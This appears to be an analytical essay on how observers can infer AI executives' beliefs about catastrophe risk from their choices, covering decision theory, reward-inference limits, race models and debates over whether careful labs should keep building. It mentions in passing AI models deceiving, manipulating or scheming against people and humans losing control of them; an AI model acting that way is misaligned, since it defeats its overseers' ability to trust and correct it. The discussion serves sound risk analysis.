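When Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter, Savage replied that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". According to Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, some early theorists denied that it mattered, since every pair of beliefs and utilities that fits a person's choices also makes the same predictions about further choices of that kind. This is reasonable if you only want to predict what the person will do. But Tsakas replies that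 an investor asks a real estate expert about future house prices to guide the investor's own decisions, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, people who ask what Amodei believes often want to know whether someone close to the technology thinks it is dangerous, and for that they need his actual credence.

### Jeffrey and Bolker

Savage's theory also assumes that a person's acts don't affect which state obtains. This is reasonable for someone betting on a horse race, but not for someone deciding whether to build a technology that she thinks could cause a catastrophe. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorem, drops the assumption. In his theory, a person ranks propositions, such as "we build it" or "AI goes well", by how much she would like to learn that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways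 it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

Even so, *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2025) explains that her preferences don't determine a single probability function. She could consider a disaster less likely but worse, or more likely but less bad, and still have the same preferences. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and a value of −3, and success a 75 percent chance and a value of 1. Another gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance and a value of −7.5, and success a 90 percent chance and a value of about 0.83. For both of them, probability times value is −0.75 for catastrophe and 0.75 for success, so they have the same preferences.

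*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two conditions, either of which theorists can add to restore uniqueness: that the person's utilities have no limit, or that she also judges directly which of two events is more probable. The first seems hard to check from outside. The second works, but it means asking her what she believes, which observers of AI executives hoped to avoid by looking at conduct.

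### If the person may be irrational

So far, Ruth, Omar and Ines have each chosen the act that best serves their goals, given their beliefs. A real executive may not, because she may deceive herself or keep her fears from influencing her decisions. Her conduct then depends on a third factor besides her beliefs and goals.

Machine learning researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to teach machines what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behavior and infers a "reward function", a numerical description of the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the program doesn't know how rational the person is. They split the explanation of behavior into a reward function and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and includes all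 the person's biases. Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner, since one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the goal.

That planner is silly, and the natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and several silly explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

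- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own lights.

Reversing both the goals and the planner in an ordinary explanation also produces an explanation of about the same length that fits the same behavior. If Ruth's conduct fits someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and is fairly good at it, it also fits someone who wants a catastrophe and is reliably bad at causing one. More observations won't rule out the second explanation, even if they cover many different situations. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

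Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people nevertheless understand one another fairly well and often agree about who is being irrational. They attribute this to shared assumptions about what others want and how they tend to go wrong, which they say no amount of observation could have supplied. These assumptions let us dismiss the mirror image of Ruth, since hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. But they are less helpful in choosing between an executive who thinks the risk is small and one who thinks it is large and manages not to dwell on it, because both types are familiar.

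How people choose also matters when they choose sensibly. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn people's goals from their comparisons of two short stretches of behavior. Unlimited comparisons are enough to recover goals that lead to the same best behavior as their actual goals if people judge each stretch by how far it departs from the best possible decisions. But Knox and colleagues proved that in several settings even unlimited comparisons may not be enough if people judge each stretch by the reward collected along the way.

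Economists have a parallel field, dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences and beliefs from a series of their decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that in each, explaining behavior involves far more unknowns than observed quantities. Even with only two states and two possible actions, their formula gives 11 unknowns (the person's rewards, beliefs and patience) and 2 observed choice probabilities. An economist can always fit the data perfectly by assuming that people find an action rewarding to the extent that they tend to take it, but this assumption doesn't explain their choices.

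Rawat and Rust warn that two explanations that fit past behavior equally well can lead to different predictions once circumstances change. A self-driving car that learned its goals from city drivers may do well in the city but fail on country roads if it treats a feature of city traffic as something the drivers wanted. Similarly, an observer who is wrong about why an executive builds AI may predict her conduct correctly for years and then misjudge how she will respond to a new law or safety technique.

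### Knowing the goal

An observer can recover beliefs from choices if the goal is known. Rawat and Rust's example is a study of professional tennis that Rust co-wrote with three colleagues. Servers choose where to aim based on how they think each direction affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could assume that winning is worth 1 to the server and losing 0. Using that assumption and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, the researchers inferred the servers' beliefs from their serves. They concluded that players serve less well than they could because some of those beliefs are wrong.

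No rules set an AI executive's goals the way the rules of tennis set a player's, and those goals are a large part of what people are arguing about. If an observer assumed that an executive wants to maximize profit, the company's spending could reveal something about how much revenue she expects. It would reveal little about how likely she thinks extinction is, because someone who cared only about profit would consider extinction no worse than bankruptcy.

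Economists often fix the beliefs instead, by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which researchers can estimate from data. That is a strong assumption even for car buyers. It is useless for AI catastrophe because nobody knows the actual probability, and we want to know an executive's credence partly as a clue to it.

### Varying the stakes or the odds

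An observer who doesn't know the goal might learn it from other choices in which the stakes vary but the belief stays the same. As Ruth, Omar and Ines showed, making catastrophe three times as bad isn't enough, because it gives the observer the exact product of the odds and *L*/*B* but not the two factors. The observer needs stakes whose value to the person is known in both states, as with an ordinary bet on an event that leaves her need for money unchanged. An executive could make such a bet on a minor AI accident at another company, but not on extinction. A bet on an accident that would ruin her own company is doubtful too, because she would need the money more if it happened.

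Another approach is to keep the stakes as they are but tell people what probability to assume. Suppose someone asks Ruth, Omar and Ines how high the risk would have to be, if they knew it exactly, for them to stop. Ruth would say 50 percent, Omar 25 and Ines about 9. The answers show *L*/*B* and put a ceiling on each person's credence, since someone who would stop at 9 percent and is still building must think the risk is lower than that. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two of the several versions of this idea. The one from 1983 depends on an arbitrary choice of the supposed probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique belief, while the one first proposed in 1981 does guarantee a unique belief.

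Interviewers could already use this method with AI executives. Altman has come close to answering the question. When he said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, he implied that he would stop at a very low level of risk. If he meant it, and if stopping would remove the risk, then OpenAI's continued work suggests that he also thinks the risk is very low, as he says he does. But the question is hypothetical, so the observer is again relying on what executives say.

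Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that observers can recover a person's goals by watching that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. Researchers can arrange this for a laboratory subject, but they can't watch the head of an AI company make the same series of decisions again in a world with different dangers.

### Asking about something else

The wife's credence seemed impossible to determine because her husband's health affects what money is worth to her. Tsakas solves this by asking her about a proxy, a related event that she has no further reason to care about once she knows whether her husband has recovered.

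Suppose he takes part in a drug trial, with a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. If he recovers, she won't mind which one he took, and the same is true if he doesn't. A researcher can therefore use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, first on the supposition that he recovers and then on the supposition that he stays paralyzed. Say her answers are 80 percent and 40 percent. Let *x* be her overall credence that he will recover. Since the overall chance that he got the drug is 50 percent,

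0.80 × *x* + 0.40 × (1 − *x*) = 0.50

so *x* is 25 percent. Her credence that he got the placebo and will recover is then 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percent. He had a 50 percent chance of getting the placebo, so her credence that he will recover if he got it is 5/50, or 10 percent. A placebo makes no difference to his illness, so this is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial.

The method requires four assumptions: the person doesn't care about the proxy once the main question is settled, she accepts the stated odds, she thinks the proxy is related to the main event, and some case, like the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged. Tsakas stresses that observers can't verify the first, second and fourth from her choices, so the method replaces one untestable assumption with others that are easier to believe.

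Another of Tsakas's examples uses a doctor's prediction instead of a drug trial. The doctor predicts that the husband will recover, but there is a 50 percent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. Similarly, one could tell an AI executive that an auditor has predicted a catastrophe, and that there is a 50 percent chance the auditor was guessing at random. One could then ask her how likely it is that the auditor was a real expert, supposing first that the catastrophe happens and then that it doesn't.

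If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody can pay the executive for a good answer to the first question, and her answer to the second isn't enough on its own. If the wife had said only that the chance of the drug was 40 percent supposing her husband stayed paralyzed, her credence in his recovery could have been anything from zero to 100 percent. If the catastrophe leaves survivors, someone could eventually settle both bets, but the executive might well care whether the auditor she ignored was a real expert, because people would blame her more if so. She could still answer both questions as a thought experiment. Her answers would be harder to fake than a p(doom), because the credence they imply isn't obvious without algebra, but she would have no stake in getting them right.

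### Paying to reduce the risk

Drèze found a solution for cases where a person can change the probability of an event. What people will give up to change that probability carries information about their credence. This fits AI executives, who can affect the risk, better than it fits the wife, who can't do much about her husband's recovery.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines can each adopt a safety measure that halves the risk but sacrifices part of the gain, for instance by delaying a product. They no longer behave alike, since Ruth would give up as much as 29 percent of the gain, Omar 21 percent and Ines 18 percent. The measure halves the expected loss for all three, but it also makes success more likely. Ruth thinks catastrophe most likely, so her chance of success rises the most, by 12.5 percentage points compared with 5 for Omar and 1.6 for Ines.

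Baccelli proves a general version of this result. The observer can recover a person's beliefs if her acts shift the probabilities of the states in enough different ways. With only two states, this means that at least two acts lead to different probabilities. He also shows that some theories that depart from expected utility allow the same inference without such influence. In one of them, a person has several probabilities in mind and judges each act by the one least favorable to it. Both results require that a prize's value to the person in a given state doesn't depend on which act she chose. The result that relies on influence also assumes that influencing the outcome is no burden to her, or is the same burden however she does it.

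Real safety measures have very different costs, and executives may dislike some of them for reasons unrelated to risk. A bigger difficulty is that the observer has to know how effective the executive thinks a measure is. If Omar thought the measure would cut the risk by 69 percent, and Ruth still thought it would halve the risk, he would pay as much as she would. An executive who spends heavily on safety may therefore be very worried, or only moderately worried but confident that the spending works. One who spends little may think there is hardly any danger, or that the danger is great but nothing the company could buy would reduce it much.

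## The probability that bears on the decision: what difference one company makes

A p(doom) is normally an unconditional probability, the chance of catastrophe averaged over everything the speaker's own company might do. An executive deciding whether to build needs two action-conditional probabilities instead, the chance of catastrophe if her company builds and the chance if it abstains. The difference between them is the company's counterfactual impact on the risk.

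### Two executives who both say 18.2 percent

Maya thinks the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent if her firm builds and 22 percent if it abstains, because she considers her firm more careful than the rivals who would take its place. She is 95 percent sure that her firm will build. Paul thinks the chance is 20 percent if his firm builds and 10 percent if it abstains, because his firm sets the pace for everyone else. He is 82 percent sure that his will build. Their overall figures are

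Maya: 0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 22% = 18.2%

Paul: 0.82 × 20% + 0.18 × 10% = 18.2%

Maya and Paul would give an interviewer the same p(doom). But Maya believes building lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, while Paul believes it raises the risk by 10. If they care only about avoiding catastrophe, Maya should build and Paul should stop.

They probably care about other things too. Let *B* again be the gain from the firm's success and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. Paul can expect 0.80*B* − 0.20*L* if he builds and −0.10*L* if he abstains, so he should build only if *L* is less than eight times *B*. Maya can expect 0.82*B* − 0.18*L* if she builds and −0.22*L* if she abstains, so she should build however large *L* is. The worse she thinks extinction would be, the more reason she has to build, so an observer would be wrong to infer from her building that she doesn't mind the danger.

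*B* is also a difference. If rivals would cure the same diseases a year later without Paul's firm, *B* includes only the value of having the cures a year sooner, plus whatever he and his firm gain. That is much less than the value of the cures themselves, which is what executives usually talk about.

An executive's stated p(doom) also depends on what that executive expects to do. If Paul persuaded his board to stop, his p(doom) would drop to 10 percent, even though he would have learned nothing new about AI.

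The two conditional probabilities must describe what building or abstaining would cause. Suppose an executive has promised to stop if tests show that nobody can make advanced AI safe. She thinks catastrophe is 80 percent likely if the tests show this and 10 percent likely otherwise, whatever her firm does. If asked how likely catastrophe is given that her firm stops, she should say 80 percent, and given that it builds, 10 percent. Stopping looks more dangerous only because she would stop in response to bad news. To get the numbers she needs, she should imagine her firm stopping tomorrow for no particular reason, and ask how rivals would respond and what would happen next.

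### Amodei's argument for building

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes a case much like Maya's. Amodei argues that the odds of disaster depend on how people build AI. He recalls that before he founded Anthropic, people sometimes imagined the odds were fixed, as if building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", and he thought they were wrong. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether humans lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

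He also thinks that one careful company can make other companies' models safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and its responsible practices help it recruit. Amodei asks new hires who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure. He concludes that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. This puts him on Maya's side, but we can't tell from it whether the gap is 4 points or a tenth of a point.

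Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition fits the rest of his argument, because if no safe method existed, a careful company would have nothing useful to teach its rivals and its presence would still speed them up. But Amodei also says that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, so the promise to stop means little until someone specifies how much risk counts as safe.

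### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

One objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Amodei partly grants this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying, imperfectly, to manage this tension, and has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do so.

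In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) thinks Anthropic has made things worse on balance. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit about three months before writing the letter. The letter argues that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, sped up Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh has no obvious grudge, since the letter calls the company's founding premise sincere and credits it with making sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run.

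One reply is that extra time is more useful at some stages than at others. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company that sped up the field early and slows it down late could still do more good than harm. But this requires that the slowdown happens and that the early years had little other use. Governments might have used those years to draft laws and negotiate treaties.

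Some experimental evidence also counts against the idea that a careful leader makes other companies more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, a careful leader could make the companies behind it less careful. However, the players in such a game have no recruits, customers or reporters to please, and Amodei's mechanism is supposed to work through those people.

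The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing rivals into both. This could be a good trade if the best current safety practices were enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate". In his view, rivals are speeding up and copying a standard that won't work. He also points out that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, though less powerfully, so Amodei's argument gives Anthropic a better reason to stay in the field than to lead it.

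Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruiting story. Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so candidates may praise a practice they don't much care about. Rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters for hiring.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in an October post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough. In Maya's example, a risk of 18 percent is better than 22 percent but still appalling. Even if she is right about her firm's impact, she hasn't shown that anyone should be content with the result.

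### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies. Bengio (2026) rejects the claim that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each American company's claim that it must get there first because only it would deploy the technology morally. He thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He says the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources, and admits that he once talked himself out of taking the danger seriously.

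Bengio also infers the chief executives' beliefs from their conduct, writing that their actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He is saying that they think catastrophe is about as likely whether or not their company stops, not that they don't believe in the risk.

An employee's choice differs from a chief executive's because the company carries on after the employee leaves. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so if you turn down an alignment job there, someone just as capable who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. Halberstadt adds that insiders have far more influence than outsiders, and that resigning, particularly in coordination with colleagues, has much more effect than never having applied. That last point supports Bengio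 as much as Halberstadt, because Bengio is asking insiders for something close to a coordinated resignation.

Bengio's researchers would also have somewhere else to work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. An employee would therefore need to compare what she would achieve at Anthropic, allowing for whoever would replace her, with what she would achieve elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he moved to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

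Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA* (his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), defends staying in the race, at least for companies that take the danger seriously. He would prefer a global pause and wants people to work for one, but he also wants a plan in case they fail. In his fallback, the safety-minded companies at the front agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the next, less careful company allows, and use that time for alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. A company that has already quit has no lead to use this way. He calls the plan dangerous but hard to improve on if the race can't be stopped.

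Much of the disagreement is about how much one company's exit would increase the chance of a global pause. Alexander thinks critics are giving up the fallback for an "infinitesimal" increase or none. If a leading company's exit raised that chance by, say, 20 percentage points, the case for quitting would be much stronger.

### Five firms that are each right

Suppose there are five firms, each run by someone like Maya. Each firm that races shares safety research that lowers the risk by 4 points. The race slows only if all five hold back.

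| Firms racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0 | 5% |

Each executive is right that dropping out alone would raise the risk from 18 to 22 percent. Even three firms dropping out together would raise it. But if all five held back, the risk would be 5 percent. So five people can each be right about their own firm and still end up with more than three times the risk they could have had.

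If the firms care only about the risk, they mainly need to trust one another. Once four have held back, a fifth that raced would raise the risk from 5 percent to 34 percent, so it does better to hold back too. Now suppose that winning also brings a prize, which each firm values as much as a 40-point cut in the risk, and that the firms that race have equal chances of winning it. A firm that races alone then gains a prize worth 40 points and adds 29 points of risk, so it races. Racing becomes the best choice for each firm whatever the others do. If all five race, each gets a prize worth 8 points on average and faces a risk of 18 percent, which it considers worse than no prize and a risk of 5 percent.

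This second game is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it, because each firm does better by breaking its promise. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing to artificial general intelligence treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper objects that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

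The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that company leaders are motivated partly by money and partly by the reasoning "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (openparliament.ca). He thinks they would like someone to defuse the race and are wrong to believe that nobody can. He also thinks that restricting access to the huge quantities of chips the race requires would slow it down. If he is right, an executive who compares only building with abstaining alone has left out a third option, helping to bring about joint restraint.

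### What the race models imply about leaving

In the five-firm game, each departure raises the risk by assumption. In formal models of the race, a departure usually lowers it. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

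Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. In exchange, the team accepts an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

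The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

If one of five teams leaves, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percentage points. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

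In this model, enmity between two teams raises the risk from zero to one in two. An executive convinced that a rival's victory would be a disaster has a reason to stay in the race, but that conviction also makes the race more dangerous. Zarkesh describes something like this at Anthropic, where distrust of other developers is a large part of the case for advancing AI capabilities. The letter says that the company's hawkish views of competitors and of China have also hampered cooperation.

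Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how the risk changes when one lab's pace is fixed and its rivals adjust. Three labs race to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, which Gan assumes, based on a published scenario, carries a 75 percent risk. If one lab cuts that research to almost nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule holding all three labs to the same very slow pace would reduce the risk to 6 percent. If only two labs had been in the race from the start, the risk would be 53 percent.

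Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. For example, if the prize is smaller, rivals may speed up when a competitor holds back slightly. But in this model, as in most cases of the older model, joint restraint helps much more than one company leaving the race, which helps only a little.

Neither model can represent Amodei's main claims. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same motives, Gan assumes that every lab makes the same safety effort, and neither model includes the spread of one company's safety techniques to the others. So if Maya is right that her firm's departure would raise the risk, it must be because her firm is more careful than the ones that would replace it, or because its methods and habits spread. A skeptic should ask her for evidence of either.

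### What sincere reasoning predicts

Someone who builds for Maya's reasons should, among other things, work harder for joint restraint than someone who uses them as an excuse. In the five-firm game, Maya accepts an 18 percent risk only because she can't bring it down to 5 percent on her own. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence also takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". He thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of this.

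Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the pace of progress would come through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. Someone who thinks that slowing down alone achieves little would propose this plan, but so would someone who wanted credit for requesting a slowdown that he never expected to happen. A company's support for a rule that put it at a disadvantage would be stronger evidence of what its executives believe. Zarkesh points out that any method of pacing will suit some labs better than others, and expects each lab to lean toward methods that serve its own interests.

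A sincere executive should also respond to good news about her rivals. If they become more careful, the risk without her firm falls, and so does her reason to stay. If Maya's estimate of that risk dropped from 22 percent to 17, she should be ready to leave, or at least to slow down. Someone making excuses would find a new reason to continue. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because its own acceleration becomes harder to justify as it views them more charitably.

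Alexander's fallback works only if the leading companies eventually give up their lead to work on safety, so an executive who defends racing on those grounds should be willing to do so when the time comes. If she always concludes that it is too early, her argument begins to look like an excuse.

An executive could make herself easier to check by saying in advance what would make her stop. Halberstadt advises people who take alignment jobs to set their red lines publicly before they start, and executives could do the same. But a broken or withdrawn promise is still hard to interpret. Zarkesh faults Anthropic for removing its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. An executive who came to believe that pausing alone would raise the risk should withdraw such a promise, but one who simply found it inconvenient would withdraw it too.

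### An estimate that is easy to flatter

An executive can compare her overall p(doom) with surveys and other experts' figures, but she has much less to compare with her estimate of her own firm's impact. That estimate depends on confidential facts about her company, guesses about how rivals would react, and what would happen without her firm, which nobody will ever observe. If she builds AI, she can say afterward that things would have gone worse without her firm, whether they went well or badly.

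The estimate is also a small difference between two rough numbers. Maya's whole case for building is a 4-point gap, less than half the width of the bins that the superforecasters in Friedman's study could reliably use. A 5-point error would hardly matter in a p(doom), but here it could reverse the decision. If she is too pessimistic about her rivals by that much, the true risk is 18 percent with her firm and 17 percent without it, so building makes matters slightly worse.

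An executive's estimate of the difference her company makes is therefore the one most open to wishful thinking, and the people best placed to correct her may share her bias. Zarkesh didn't recognize the extent of this bias until after leaving. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes a structural pull toward working with the frontier companies rather than holding them publicly to account. It cites the preferences of the largest funder, the premium on mentors who work at a frontier company, and people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a job at one. People subject to this pull have reasons to overrate what insiders can achieve.

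We can partly check the executives' claims by comparing them. Each of the five firms in the game can be right that the risk would rise if it alone left, because each does useful safety work. But if each chief executive says that the other firms are less careful than their own, at least some of the executives are wrong.

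## Values under which a 10 to 25 percent risk is worth accepting

Suppose an executive thinks that building advanced AI carries a 25 percent risk of killing everyone, and that nobody else will build it if she doesn't. She could still build it without being irrational if she wants the benefits badly enough, which depends on what she values and whose lives she counts.

### Counting only one's own years

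Take someone who cares only about how long she herself will live. Without AI she expects 40 more years. With AI she either dies at once, with probability *p*, or lives for 40 + *x* years. Building gives her a longer life on average if

(1 − *p*) × (40 + *x*) > 40, so *x* > 40*p*/(1 − *p*)

At a risk of 25 percent, she should build if success adds more than about 13 years to her life. At 10 percent, a little over 4 extra years are enough. The gain she needs is smaller if she has less time left. With 10 years left, she should accept the 25 percent risk for about 3 more.

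The calculation counts a year of life at 110 the same as next year. It assumes that success is certain to bring the extra years, that life afterward is no better or worse than now, and that she faces no danger from AI if she abstains. It also gives no weight to anyone else, even to the deaths of her children. Few people are that selfish, but the result shows that the hope of a small gain can be enough to make the gamble look attractive.

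### Prosperity and longer lives

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, from the 2 percent that has been normal in the United States for 150 years. In his model, each year of using AI carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration, and society can stop at any point and keep the standard of living it has reached.

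The best time to stop using AI depends on how people value life compared with consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. A 1 percent risk of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. A year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

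How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (the curvature of utility). Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then stop only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three. But the result is fragile, because if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss from the first year of AI is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10 percent, so society shouldn't start.

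Economists measure curvature with a number that is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. At a curvature of 2, well-being has a ceiling. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, infinite consumption would raise well-being only to 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4 percent. At 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 2 percent.

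Jones's other model is closer to the gamble executives describe, because society runs the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. If it declines, growth continues at 2 percent and people live for 100 years on average. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, so that they live for 200. These are the highest risks society should accept:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
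|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 10 percent risk of extinction, but doubling people's lifespans justifies a 25 percent risk. Extra wealth can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, which doesn't limit the value of extra years of life because they are the same kind of thing that extinction would take away.

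Whether a person with fairly ordinary values should accept a risk in Amodei's range depends largely on whether she expects AI to make people live much longer. Amodei seems to expect this. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and in January he said a great increase in the human lifespan was possible.

Jones also points out that rich people should be much less willing to gamble than poor people, because extra consumption benefits them so little. Risking extinction to become richer would therefore be an unusually bad trade for a billionaire.

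These cutoffs are for a planner who weighs everyone's interests together. The planner considers a 10 percent chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. As Jones says, many people feel that extinction is worse, which would lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until safety research has reduced the risk.

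### Surgery for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, focuses on delay and considers only the interests of people already alive. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

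The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the lifespan calculation with a far larger gain. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Risking 40 remaining years for a chance at 1,400 is worthwhile at any risk below 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 33 percent, which is still above Amodei's range.

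Waiting could be better than either launching now or never launching. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting, but safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Suppose it cuts the risk by a tenth every year. If the risk starts at 25 percent, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 75 percent to 77.5. That is an improvement of about 3.3 percent, so it is worth the deaths. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the chance of survival rises only from 90 percent to 91, which isn't enough. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times for the two ends of Amodei's range:

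| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 10% | Risk starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |

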